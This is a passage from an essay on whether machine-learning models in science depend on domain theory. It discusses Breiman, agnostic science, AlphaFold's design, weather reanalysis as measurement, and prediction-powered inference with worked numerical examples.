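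But Breiman was arguing against statistical formulas, not scientific knowledge, which he used plenty of himself. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted an automatic way to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. A mass spectrum records the weights of the fragments when a molecule breaks up. Two standard statistical methods performed badly. Breiman then studied the signs that chlorine leaves in a spectrum. The best-known is a pair of peaks two mass units apart, the lighter about three times as tall, because chlorine atoms come in two common weights. He turned these signs into 1,500 yes-or-no questions for a decision tree. The tree was trained on 25,000 compounds and tested on 5,000, and it was right 95 per cent of the time.

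In an earlier project, Breiman had tried to forecast ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables recorded over seven years. The forecasts gave too many false alarms, and he called the project a failure. There too, knowledge of the subject had guided the choice of data, since commuters produced about the same emissions every weekday and changes in ozone depended on the weather. The two projects also differed in difficulty and method, so comparing them can't show how much the chemistry contributed. But in both, Breiman's black-box models relied on knowledge of the subject through the choice of data.

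### Agnostic science

The most careful defence of learning without understanding comes from the mathematicians Domenico Napoletani and Daniele Struppa and the philosopher Marco Panza. Their paper *Agnostic Science. Towards a Philosophy of Data Analysis* gave the name "agnostic science" to forecasting and analysing a phenomenon without a general, structured understanding of it. Their standard example is the DNA microarray, a plate with thousands of tiny spots, each holding a different short strand of DNA. Biologists wash it with fluorescent genetic messages from a patient's cells, and the brightness of each spot indicates how active a gene is. A program then looks for a function that gives 1 for patients with a disease and 0 for the rest, though nobody may know which genes are involved or how.

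Napoletani, Panza and Struppa (2021), in *The Agnostic Structure of Data Science Methods*, call the way mathematics enters this work "forcing". Analysts apply a technique because it puts the data into a convenient form, whether or not the technique corresponds to anything in the phenomenon. For instance, they may treat a whole-number quantity as if it varied smoothly so that they can use calculus. Napoletani and colleagues do not count every huge or unmanageable calculation as agnostic. They exclude Google's PageRank, which ranked web pages using more data than anyone could follow, because its designers knew why it should work.

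Napoletani and colleagues also answer a warning by the mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo, who proved that any sufficiently large collection of data must contain meaningless patterns. They reply that the collections in the proof are far larger than real ones, and that a useful function must match every training example, not just some of them. Requiring a match to every example gives little protection. Suppose 10,000 genes were on or off purely at random in ten patients. The chance that a given gene matches the pattern of illness in all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about ten genes would match perfectly by luck. Testing on new patients exposes these chance matches, and that test is part of the method but separate from the fit.

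Even these writers claim much less than Anderson. They welcome any available understanding, and they grant that blind methods, like traditional ones, depend on inductive inference, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones.

### The same premise, opposite conclusions

Several philosophers accept that learned models lack theory and regard this as a defect. Srećković, Berber and Filipović argued in 2022 that machine-learning models predict without explaining because they rest on data alone, whereas statisticians build models on assumptions about causes. They expected this to change how scientists work. Florian Boge argued the same year that people who write a simulation begin with a conception of what they are studying, whereas people who train a network begin with a conception of the data. He thought that trained networks were therefore too poor in concepts to reveal mechanisms, and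 that their spread could profoundly change science.

Boon starts from nearly the same premise and concludes that little will change. She grants, partly for the sake of argument, that a learning program needs no law or mechanism, though she notes that current programs still depend on background knowledge to varying degrees. She considers learned models useful for prediction and classification but denies that their output can replace science, because people need knowledge they can understand to ask good questions, design interventions and see analogies.

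### Andrews's argument from induction

In *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025), Mel Andrews rejects the shared premise that a learned model can be free of theory. Andrews starts from David Hume's problem of induction. Past sunrises alone don't guarantee that the sun will rise tomorrow. Predicting that it will requires a further assumption, and even counting several mornings as instances of the same event requires a concept of sunrise. Training a model is induction, because it extracts a pattern from a sample and extends it to new cases, so it needs background assumptions too.

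Andrews supports the first step with John Norton's view that facts about the subject, not general rules, justify inductions. In Norton's example, chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius can conclude that all bismuth does, because they know that bismuth is an element and that samples of an element behave alike. They can't conclude from a few samples of wax that all wax melts at the same temperature, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must lie in what people know about the materials.

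Andrews blames the widespread belief in theory-free learning on what she calls the theory-free ideal, the notion that science becomes more objective as it gets rid of prior ideas about its subject. This ideal exaggerates the sensible rule that researchers should not let what they already believe settle the answer. She compares it with the ideal of science free from moral and political values, and argues that scientists who deny the influence of theory or values merely hide it from criticism.

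### No free lunch

The first step has a mathematical counterpart in computer science, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose, for example, that an illness depends in some unknown way on two genes, A and B, each of which is on or off. A patient can have neither gene on, only A, only B, or both. A rule labels each of these four kinds of patient ill or healthy, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

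Suppose doctors have examined the first three kinds of patient and want to predict the health of people with both genes on. Whatever the doctors have seen, exactly two rules fit it, one in which people with both genes on are ill and one in which they are healthy. Any method of prediction is therefore right for one rule in each of the eight possible pairs, or eight of the 16 rules.

The table compares three methods. The majority method predicts whichever outcome was more common among the three kinds already seen, and the contrarian method predicts the opposite. The one-gene method assumes that at most one gene matters. Six rules fit this assumption: everybody is ill, nobody is ill, or people are ill exactly when one gene is in a given state (A on, A off, B on or B off).

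| Method | Right on the 6 rules where at most one gene matters | Right on the other 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Contrarian | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One-gene | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If at most one gene matters, the one-gene method is always right. But suppose people get ill only when both genes are on. The first three kinds of patient are then healthy, so the method wrongly predicts that the fourth is too, and the data contain no sign of the error. Wolpert's theorem generalizes this result by showing that, averaged over all possible rules with equal weight, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen.

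The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable rule for which patients are ill. With 20 genes there are about a million kinds of patient, and nearly all the rules assign illness to them as if by tossing a coin for each kind. We have no reason to think that all these rules are equally likely in nature, so the theorem does not imply that all methods are equally good on real problems. Breiman's forests did beat his single trees. Andrews says that the theorem's philosophical meaning is disputed and that she uses it "with some artistic license".

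More importantly for her argument, the theorem does not specify where the assumptions have to come from. The assumption that at most one gene matters is a claim about biology, but the assumption that similar patients usually have similar outcomes requires little more than an orderly world, and the same kind of assumption could be made about house prices. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argued in 2021 that many learning algorithms are general procedures to which the user must supply a set of candidate functions for each application. On that view, the assumptions are still needed, but an engineer could sometimes choose them without knowing the science.

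Andrews defines "theory" broadly enough to include any conceptualization of the subject. In that sense she is right, contrary to Anderson, that models trained on data depend on theory, because somebody decided what to measure and what to predict. But by "theory" Boge and Srećković's group meant assumptions about the mechanism behind the data, and the argument from induction does not prove that every learned model contains such assumptions.

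### Flat maps of cells

Andrews also makes a practical argument by comparing a failure, in maps of cells, with a success. Biologists can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of up to millions of cells, which gives every cell a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. To visualise the data, they commonly reduce it to a few tens of dimensions, then to two with a program called t-SNE or UMAP. The picture shows coloured islands, which they interpret as types of cell.

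Some distortion is unavoidable. In three dimensions, four cells can all be equally far from one another, at the corners of a pyramid with equal edges, but four points on paper cannot. If we put them at the corners of a square with sides of 1, the diagonals are 1.41. With thousands of dimensions, far more cells can be equally distant from one another, and the program has to distort most of those distances, so somebody must decide which ones to preserve.

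In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the procedure on data whose shape they already knew. Nobody could have inferred that shape from the resulting map, which also showed groupings that did not exist. Chari and Pachter concluded that the usual sequence of steps reliably preserves neither local nor global structure. They recommended that biologists decide in advance which features they care about and use a method designed to preserve those features. Andrews regards the case as typical of the theory-free ideal, since users recommend these maps as free of human bias.

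Her example of success is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, whose designers used biology at every stage. But two cases picked for their outcomes can't establish that theory made the difference. Being able to check the results may have mattered as much. AlphaFold's designers had many thousands of measured structures and a blind public test, while users of the maps had no right answers to check against. A cell map made with more biology but no such check might also have misled people.

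### Building a model and using it

In *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026) reply to Andrews and to the many philosophers who agree with her. They argue that nobody needs domain theory to build a learned model, though they accept that scientists need it to use one, because without it they wouldn't know what an output of 0.8 means. They call an activity "theory-indifferent" if people can carry it out without referring to the domain theory, even if some choose to refer to it.

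They contrast this with a standard model of epidemics, in which S people can catch a disease, I are infectious and R have recovered or died, out of a population of N:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how fast the infection passes on and γ how fast people stop being infectious. Nobody could write these equations without some idea of contagion and immunity. The number of infectious people grows only while βS/N exceeds γ. If β is 0.3 a day and γ is 0.1 a day, the epidemic starts to decline once fewer than a third of the population can still catch the disease. We can derive this threshold from the equations before the epidemic has peaked anywhere.

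Termine and colleagues then go through the steps of building a learned model. An automatic procedure sets the adjustable numbers, and it is the same whether the model predicts cancer risks or incomes. Engineers choose the general design according to the format of the data, so they might use one kind of network for images and another for time series, whatever the data represent. Older programs needed experts to pick out useful features, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex in a scan, but newer networks extract features from the pixels automatically.

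One consequence is that designs are easy to reuse in other sciences. Termine and colleagues imagine a network, Netty, that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. An engineer who needs to detect arthritis can retrain it on images of knees and adjust a few settings without learning anything about joints. Financial analysts have reused the epidemic equations to describe the spread of risk between firms, but first they had to argue that financial trouble spreads like an infection.

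Biologists and doctors classify their records using the concepts of their fields, so the data already contain domain theory before training starts. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection". They argue that a model inherits the theory passively and that nobody uses it to build the model. They don't count collecting and labelling data as part of building the model, because different people usually do that work earlier.

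Much depends on where they draw this line. Netty's engineer can ignore joints only because a doctor has already marked which knees have arthritis. The engineer's own work is theory-indifferent, which Andrews's general argument tends to obscure, but the whole job of making an arthritis detector is not. Termine and colleagues also measure success by accuracy on cases drawn from the same source as the training examples, where domain theory helps least.

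### Formulas that fit

Termine and colleagues compare learned models with what philosophers call phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without deriving it from anything deeper. Such models start from measurements, use whatever mathematical form is convenient, and serve for prediction more than explanation. A classic example is the formula that the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer published in 1885 for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen:

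λ = 3645.6 · n²/(n² − 4) ångströms

Setting n to 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives 6562.1, 4860.8, 4340.0 and 4101.3, and the measured values were 6562.1, 4860.7, 4340.1 and 4101.2. Balmer did not know why the formula worked. He used it to predict a fifth line near 3970, then learned that astronomers had already seen one there. Niels Bohr derived the formula from a model of the atom in 1913.

The comparison is helpful, though Balmer's formula has one fitted number and a learned model may have millions. It is also contested. Humphreys's commentary on agnostic science led to a discussion of epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to describe the paths of the planets. Napoletani, Panza and Struppa (2013), in *Processes Rather Than Descriptions?*, answered that models in data analysis are not equivalent to epicycles as astronomers first used them. They held that agnostic science has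 more to do with the kind of question people ask and the process that finds the answer. A model's origin in data also doesn't settle whether it has theoretical content. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025), in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, argue that data can yield theoretically grounded models.

If theory is optional in building a model, the useful question is whether to include it. Termine and colleagues want philosophers to turn to this question, and some physicists have an answer for their own work. Beauchemin (2026), a particle physicist at Tufts University, discussed a learned method for "unfolding", or working back from what a detector recorded to what the particles did. The method needs an inductive bias to come close to working for all kinds of collision, so Beauchemin considers theory-ladenness desirable here. In their draft book *The Modelling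 Structure of AI-Based Science*, Ratti, Ladyman and Termine (2026) treat learned models as technical artefacts, things people make for a purpose, and describe them at five levels of abstraction. This approach might help with the dispute, because a model could depend on biology at one level and only on engineering at another.

### AlphaFold 2, part by part

Both sides discuss AlphaFold 2. Andrews uses it to show what theory contributes to machine learning, while Termine and colleagues treat it as an exception to the usual practice. Its design is public, so we can check where each part came from.

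A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Every two years, the organizers of a prediction contest called CASP give out sequences whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's backbone with a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry.

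Besides the sequence, the program receives an alignment, a table of related proteins from other species with corresponding positions lined up. Biologists had long known why this helps. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may no longer fit together unless the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years, even if they are far apart along the chain. To find related proteins, DeepMind's team assembled a database of more than two billion sequences. The program can also receive up to four measured structures of similar proteins as templates.

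The network keeps two tables, the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. It passes both through 48 blocks that update each table using the other. The design of the pair table is based on geometry. If position 10 is 5 ångströms from position 40, and position 40 is 6 from position 90, then 10 and 90 can't be more than 11 apart. So the network updates each pair's entry using the entries that link its two positions to each of the remaining positions. This makes consistent distances much easier to learn but doesn't guarantee them.

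Another part of the network turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle of three atoms that can move and turn freely, and it produces the same shape however the protein is oriented. Most of the bond lengths and angles within the triangles and side chains come from standard chemistry. The network then runs three more times, each time starting from its previous output.

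DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the public archive of measured protein structures, which then held about 170,000, but most of the training examples were AlphaFold's own confident predictions for about 350,000 sequences with no measured structure. The main error measure compares predicted and true positions of atoms as seen from each amino acid in turn. This penalizes mirror images, which a simple comparison of distances would miss. Late in training, the developers added penalties for broken bonds and overlapping atoms. They also hid some letters of the alignment and trained the network to fill them in, a method borrowed from language models.

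| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Alignment of related proteins | Evolutionary biology |
| Templates | Measured structures, chosen by evolutionary relationship |
| Updates through third positions | Geometry |
| Rigid triangles, independence of orientation | Geometry |
| Bond lengths, penalties for overlaps | Chemistry |
| Attention, hidden letters, automatic fitting | General machine learning |
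| About 93 million adjustable numbers | Data |

Termine and colleagues describe the network as working through the levels of protein structure in order, from the sequence to local coils and sheets, the whole chain and finally groups of chains. The design has no such separate stages, and the 2020 version predicted single chains. Andrews's description is closer to the actual design. But neither side mentions that the table contains no force between atoms, no energy to minimize and no account of how a chain moves as it folds. AlphaFold 2 uses a force law only in an optional clean-up after the prediction, and this step barely changes the accuracy. It therefore has a great deal of domain theory but predicts structures without a theory in the strict sense of general laws.

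DeepMind's team tested how much some of these parts mattered by removing them and retraining. Leaving out the templates made little difference. Replacing the part that ignores orientation also lowered accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed the repeated runs as well. The model depended more on evolutionary information, and accuracy dropped when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences.

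OpenFold, a public reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, provides further evidence. In training experiments published in 2024, it scored over 0.81 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1 when trained on only 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, and 0.83 when trained on all the data. This favours Andrews, because a general-purpose network would be unlikely to learn protein geometry from so few examples.

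### After AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, includes less theory than its predecessor in several respects, which we might not expect if theory were the reason for AlphaFold's success. It also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, for which rigid triangles are awkward, so the developers dropped the triangles, along with the arithmetic that ignores orientation. They trained the network to start from randomly scattered atoms and move them step by step into place, and they showed it each structure turned in many random directions. They also cut the processing of the alignment to four blocks and removed the penalties for bad chemistry.

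On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed 76 per cent of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured position. Vina, a widely used docking program that scores contacts between atoms and starts from the measured shape of the protein, placed 52 per cent. But 4.4 per cent of AlphaFold 3's predicted molecules on the same test were mirror images of the real ones, and atoms sometimes overlapped. The network also tended to predict neat structures for floppy parts of proteins. The developers reduced this last problem by adding to the training data predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which show such parts as long loose ribbons. Knowledge that designers had once put into the network now entered through the training examples, which is what Termine and colleagues mean by infection.

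Researchers at Apple went further in 2025 with SimpleFold. It has no alignment, no pair table and no updates through third positions, only the standard building blocks of text and image models. Its accuracy came close to AlphaFold 2's on one common test but fell well short on the harder CASP proteins from 2020. The largest version has 3 billion adjustable numbers, about 30 times as many as AlphaFold 2. It learned from some 9 million structures, nearly all of them predictions by earlier models, and it relies on a separate network trained on protein sequences. Engineers can now leave almost all the biology out of the design, as Termine and colleagues would expect, but only with far more training examples, most of which come from earlier models that had the biology built in.

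Others have put some physics back. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion released Boltz-2 in 2025. It can correct its predictions as it makes them, pushing overlapping atoms apart and turning mirror-image molecules the right way round. Its developers also trained it on simulations of moving molecules, which calculate forces from physical models. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of unfamiliar proteins and small molecules. The company did not publish the design, so outsiders can't tell how much chemistry it built in.

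## Can a model's output count as data or as a measurement?

SimpleFold's developers trained it on predicted structures as if they were measurements. Meteorologists have treated calculated values as data for much longer. To start a forecast, they need the temperature, pressure and wind at every point of a regular grid, but stations, ships, balloons and satellites leave many points without measurements.

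### Combining a forecast with a reading

In the 1950s, the first programs that filled a weather model's grid estimated each missing value from the nearest observations, which could be very far away. Weather centres now use *data assimilation*, which estimates the state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a forecast from a model run started a few hours earlier, weighting each according to its errors. A model run without new observations drifts away from the real weather, as the University of Reading explains in an introduction to the method, so the centres have to repeat the process several times a day.

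Suppose the forecast for a town is 20 degrees, with an error variance (the average squared error) of 1. A thermometer there reads 22 degrees, with an error variance of 0.5. The weight on the reading is the forecast's variance divided by the sum of the two:

weight = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

estimate = 20 + 0.67 × (22 − 20) = 21.3 degrees

variance = (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33

Combining the forecast with the thermometer reading gives a more accurate estimate than either one alone, even though the forecast is less accurate than the thermometer, because their errors are unrelated and partly cancel.

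The same answer comes from finding the temperature x that minimizes (x − 20)²/1 + (x − 22)²/0.5. The sum is 3 at 21 degrees, 4 at 22 and 2.67 at 21.3. This approach also works with millions of observations. In a method called 4D-Var, the program searches only the weather histories that the forecast model could produce for the one that best fits all the observations over several hours. For a pendulum, it would start with a guessed angle and speed, calculate the swing, compare it with every noisy reading, adjust the starting values and repeat.

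Data assimilation can also correct estimates for places where nobody took a reading, because forecast errors in neighbouring places tend to be correlated. For example, a second town might have a forecast of 18 degrees, no thermometer, and a forecast error that has a correlation of 0.6 with the first town's. The first town's reading of 22 then raises the second town's estimate by 0.6 / 1.5 × 2, or 0.8 degrees, and reduces its variance from 1 to 0.76. Far from any instrument, the estimate is just the forecast, which can still be informative because it started from earlier observations made elsewhere. Wendy Parker's *Computer Simulation, Measurement and Data Assimilation* describes a case from 1985 in which a fault at a telecommunications centre blocked many weather reports from North Africa, and data assimilation filled the gap with a large vortex in the wind. Satellite observations that the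 program had not used showed that the vortex was real.

The calculation assumes that forecast errors average out to zero. If the model is always 1.5 degrees too cold in the first town, a third of that error, 0.5 degrees, remains in the estimate. The calculated variance is still 0.33 because it doesn't include this constant error.

### Reanalysis

A *reanalysis* is a record of past weather made by running data assimilation over decades of observations. Forecasters also save their daily estimates, but they keep improving their models, and each improvement can look like a change in the climate. To avoid this, a reanalysis uses one model and one method throughout. ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces, gives hourly values back to 1940 on a grid with points about 31 km apart. Its temperatures for the middle of the Southern Ocean in 1950 depend mostly on the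 forecast model, but they come in the same format as its temperatures for Paris, which depend more on observations. Some artificial jumps remain because the instruments changed. Satellites, for instance, began to supply large amounts of data in the 1970s.

Scientists use these records to study winds, test climate models and look for the pattern of warming that greenhouse gases should cause. Developers also train weather models on them. Many users call the values "observations", and some climate scientists object.

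### Are the values measurements?

Parker (2016), in *Reanalyses and Observations*, examined four ways in which reanalyses might differ from observations. One is that reanalyses rely on inference from theory, but so do many ordinary observations. Meteorologists correct rain gauge readings for drops that wind carries past the gauge, and often calculate humidity from two thermometers and a barometer. Another is that reanalyses depend on forecasts. Parker accepted this difference but thought it mattered only if the forecasts were inaccurate. She took a similar view of filling gaps with a prior guess, since standard global temperature records also fill gaps, using assumptions about how smoothly temperature varies.

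She thought the fourth difference was the important one. A manufacturer can test a thermometer against a reference and state that its readings are good to within 0.15 degrees. Nobody has a reference for the whole atmosphere, which is largely why reanalyses are needed. Many reanalyses therefore came with no error estimates at all. ERA5 does have them, based on ten slightly different runs, but these estimates leave out most errors that all ten runs share.

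Parker argues that a simulation by itself can't measure anything, because measuring requires physical contact with the thing measured. But a simulation can be one step in a measurement that starts from instruments. On this view, an astronomer who measures where the moon is today and calculates where it was five months ago has measured its earlier position. Parker calls data assimilation a measuring practice "still under development", because its errors are not well enough known and it is unclear whether the number at a single grid point describes that point, the surrounding box of air or neither. *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data* (2016) argues that some simulation results can be as empirical and as new as some familiar measurements.

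The Twentieth Century Reanalysis is a good test of these ideas because it deliberately leaves out all thermometer readings over land. It uses air pressure and the temperature and ice cover of the sea instead. Some sceptics had blamed the recorded warming of the land on badly placed thermometers and growing cities, neither of which could have affected this calculation. In 2013 Gilbert Compo and colleagues reported that the reanalysis showed much the same land warming as the thermometers. The two records differed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed, so at least one of those uncertainties was too small, but the result is still strong evidence against the sceptics' explanation.

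The meteorologists Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017), in *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"*, replied that it isn't useful to treat all these data as the same kind. They compared a measurement to a fossil, a quantity derived from satellite signals to a museum skeleton with some bones reconstructed, and a reanalysis to a computer animation of the dinosaur. They also listed phenomena that reanalyses get wrong, such as polar lows, which are small, hurricane-like storms that form at high latitudes. Studies found that reanalyses contained only about half of the observed polar lows. Hoffman and colleagues doubted that a single published error estimate could help, since a researcher checking a climate model and a company choosing a site for wind turbines need to know about different errors in the same winds.

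The critics say that they agree with Parker on almost everything, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about labels. The polar lows are more useful because they show that a reanalysis may be accurate enough for one purpose and unfit for another. There is a strong case for calling estimates of average warming since the nineteenth century measurements. Parker makes that case in *Climate Science* (2024) for thermometer-based estimates, which stay much the same when different teams use different methods and data.

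### Instruments that learn

Weather models contain equations that people can inspect, but some instruments get their rule for turning signals into quantities from training. The computer scientist Žliobaitė (2025) argues in *AI in Science* that uncertainty in an ordinary instrument limits the conclusions people can draw from a measurement, while with a learned instrument the choice of training data, model and error measure also helps to decide what counts as an outcome.

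Suppose two teams train programs to estimate tree cover from satellite photographs. One team's foresters marked only trees taller than five metres, while the other's also marked shrubs. Both outputs are called "tree cover", but they measure different things. Older surveys could differ in the same way, but they usually had a written definition that users could compare. With the trained programs, the definition may exist only in the foresters' habits and the programs' fitted parameters.

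In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to estimate air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors, then tested them on later readings. The models had similar average errors, similarly reliable error ranges and similar responses to added noise, but the gap between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature. She concluded that the outputs were good predictions but not measurements of a well-defined quantity, because the value depended on which model a scientist chose. She recommends training several versions and checking whether they agree.

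The check is good, but the conclusion seems too strong for this example. The two models differed by less than half a degree, while each was typically wrong by around a degree. Metrologists, who study measurement, would normally call two instruments consistent if they differ by less than their stated errors. Even so, a small systematic gap can matter. If one model reads 0.3 degrees lower than the other on cool days and 0.4 higher on warm days, their estimates of the difference between warm and cool days will disagree by 0.7 degrees, however many days a scientist averages. Agreement between versions doesn't guarantee accuracy, since they can share an error, as force models trained on PBE energies do.

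### Instrument or model?

Moev (2026), in *Are the AI models used in science really models?*, argues that the neural networks used in most sciences are measuring instruments and should not be called models. He is replying to Emily Sullivan, who holds that networks work like toy models, which are very simple models that show how something could happen. Moev found that economists mainly use networks to predict and measure.

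His main example is a trial in India, where many farmers pollute the air by burning the stubble left after a harvest. Kelsey Jack and her colleagues offered some of them money not to burn it. To check compliance in person, the researchers would have had to visit each field within a few days of a fire, before the traces disappeared, and they didn't know when each farmer would harvest. Instead, they used a program trained to recognize burn scars in satellite images. Paying farmers entirely after the harvest did not reduce burning, but paying part of the money in advance did.

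Moev explains the program's role with a distinction from the philosopher Eran Tal. An *indication* is the state of the instrument, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and an *outcome* is the value that people infer for the object being measured. The program's label, "burn scar", is an indication. Inferring the outcome, that the farmer burned the stubble, requires assuming that nothing else caused the scar. Moev reserves the word "model" for the assumptions used to infer an outcome from an indication.

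The distinction is helpful, but it doesn't show that a network can't be a model. Moev grants that some models serve as instruments. For example, the equation for small pendulum swings gives g = 4π²L/T², so anyone with a ruler and a clock can use it to measure gravity. The trial's program was a random forest, not a neural network, which Moev acknowledges but considers unimportant. One use he describes, predicting next month's share prices, doesn't fit the word "instrument". A fire changes the light that reaches a satellite, but next month's prices can't have affected the program's input. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) takes a middle view, doubting that generic networks represent the things they predict but arguing that networks with theory built into their design can. On that account, AlphaFold 2, with its geometry and chemistry, has a better claim to be a model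 than a burn-scar detector has.

Scientists can test a trained model used as an instrument by intervening on the real object. Data & Society's *Simulated Flies* (2026) describes this approach in research on fly behaviour. If a model of a fly seems to respond to a particular cue, researchers can change the cue for a real fly and see whether its behaviour shifts as the model predicts.

### Reconstructed pots

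A program that finds a burn scar in an image is finding something the image already recorded. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or shapes, can also supply things that nobody has recorded. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn ask whether such an output can be evidence or is only a hypothesis that needs evidence.

Khosrowi and Finn start from IberianVoxel, a system that completes broken pots from ancient Iberia. It consists of two networks trained against each other on 3D scans. One produces pot shapes, and the other is trained to distinguish them from scans of real pots. Archaeologists who saw the results judged the style correct and the quality between good and very good. Khosrowi and Finn then imagine a better system, AlphaPot, which accurately restores broken pots whose original shape is known. They suppose that it restores a pot whose missing pieces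 would have revealed where it came from.

Parker (2022), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, had already called simulation results *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence that somebody has collected other evidence about the question. A person who lacks the original data, or can't work out what they imply, can learn something new about the world from a simulation. Khosrowi and Finn accept that AlphaPot's output is at least higher-order evidence and suggest that it could be more. Nobody gave AlphaPot equations for Iberian pottery, so it had to find the regularities itself, including some that experts may be unable to see. Khosrowi and Finn call the result "synthetic evidence", which is new to anyone without the same ability to find patterns.

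This is why an expert might learn from AlphaPot, but its output isn't new evidence in the way a newly excavated pot is. Suppose 90 of the 100 whole pots in the collection have flared rims, and archaeologists find 50 bodies with no rims. AlphaPot gives all 50 a flared rim, the most likely shape. If someone adds them to the collection, 140 of 150 pots have flared rims, and the share has risen from 90 to 93 per cent although nobody has found another rim. The error is worse if the 50 pots came from a village with its own style, because the restored pots would hide the difference that archaeologists could use to study trade. The new evidence is the shape of the 50 bodies, and AlphaPot is useful if it draws better conclusions from them than people can.

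### Predicted protein structures

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published AlphaFold predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and no person will ever examine most of them. Rowbottom, Curtis-Trudel and Peden (2023), in *Evidence, computation and AI*, use AlphaFold 2 to ask whether scientific evidence can include things that no scientist has thought of, and what would follow if it can. Many structural biologists prefer a more modest word than "evidence". In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues called the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

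Terwilliger's group compared AlphaFold's predictions with maps of electron density from X-ray experiments. They made the maps without using the published structures, so those structures could not bias the comparison. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the map, the predictions scored 0.56 on average and the published structures 0.86. The typical distance between a prediction and the published structure was 1.0 ångströms, compared with 0.6 between structures of the same protein in two different crystals. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score is informative, but even where it was above 90, about a tenth of the predictions had errors large enough to rule out detailed work such as drug design.

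Crystallographers have a good way to use predictions without relying on them. X-rays scattered by a protein crystal make a pattern of spots. The detector records the brightness of each spot but not the phase of its wave (where the crests fall), and calculating the electron density requires both. A common solution is to borrow phases from a similar structure, and an AlphaFold prediction is often similar enough. The crystallographer positions the predicted structure in a model of the crystal, calculates a density map and adjusts the atoms to fit the measured spots.

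The danger is that a map made with borrowed phases tends to resemble the structure that supplied them, even where that structure is wrong. So crystallographers delete a doubtful part, recalculate the map and see whether the density for it reappears. They also keep about 5 per cent of the spots out of the fitting, much as developers hold back test cases, and calculate

R = Σ |F_obs − F_calc| / Σ F_obs

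for those spots alone, where F_obs is the measured strength of each wave and F_calc the strength that the structure implies. Atoms placed at random give about 0.59, and a good structure gives roughly 0.2 to 0.25. A wrong prediction would usually leave R high, and the crystallographer would have to find another starting point.

The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, stopped accepting purely theoretical models in 2006. Its American website now also shows AlphaFold predictions, but marks them with a different symbol. This seems sensible, because if predictions entered the archive as measurements, developers of later programs would unknowingly train on them and score their programs on agreement with AlphaFold.

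### Correcting predictions with a measured sample

Often researchers need only an average, such as the share of fields that farmers burned, and don't need every prediction to be right. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and his colleagues published in 2023, lets them use predictions as data without trusting them. They take the average prediction over all cases, then subtract the average error on a smaller sample that somebody has measured:

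estimate = average prediction − average of (prediction − measurement) in the sample

Suppose a program examines images of 10,000 fields and labels 60 per cent of them burned. Researchers visit 400 of these fields soon enough to check whether they burned. The program labelled 244 of the 400 as burned, but only 212 were. Its average error is 32/400, or 0.08, so the corrected estimate of the burned share is 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52.

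The program makes the estimate more precise. The 400 visits alone would have given 212/400, or 0.53, with a standard error of 0.025. In the combined estimate, most of the uncertainty comes from how much the program's errors vary from field to field. If it wrongly labelled 40 unburned fields as burned and missed 8 burned ones, the standard error is 0.018. Researchers would need about 800 visits to match that without the program. If the program guessed at random, the estimate would still be right on average, but less precise than the one from the visits alone. Later versions of the method avoid this loss of precision by giving less weight to poor predictions.

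The sample of visited fields must represent all the fields. Suppose the researchers visited only fields near roads, where the average error is 0.08. If the other half of the fields are remote and have an average error of 0.20 because haze often covers them, the true average error is 0.14 and the true share is 0.46. The method still gives 0.52 with a standard error of 0.018, and nothing in the 400 visits would reveal the mistake. The safest protection is to choose the fields at random. In a trial like the Indian one, researchers should also check the program's errors in each group separately. If the program missed more fires in the villages that received money, the payments would look more effective than they were.

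Angelopoulos and his colleagues also used the method with AlphaFold to estimate how often cells attach certain chemical tags to the floppy parts of proteins. These parts are hard to identify by experiment but easy to guess from predicted structures. Treating the guesses as measurements gave a confidence interval that did not contain the right value, and adjusting them with a measured sample corrected this. Slides on AI in economics from the Brazilian institute IEPE/CdG (2026) make a similar point about text, that researchers need validation data when they use a language model's output to measure something, such as the tone of a document.

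### When an output adds evidence

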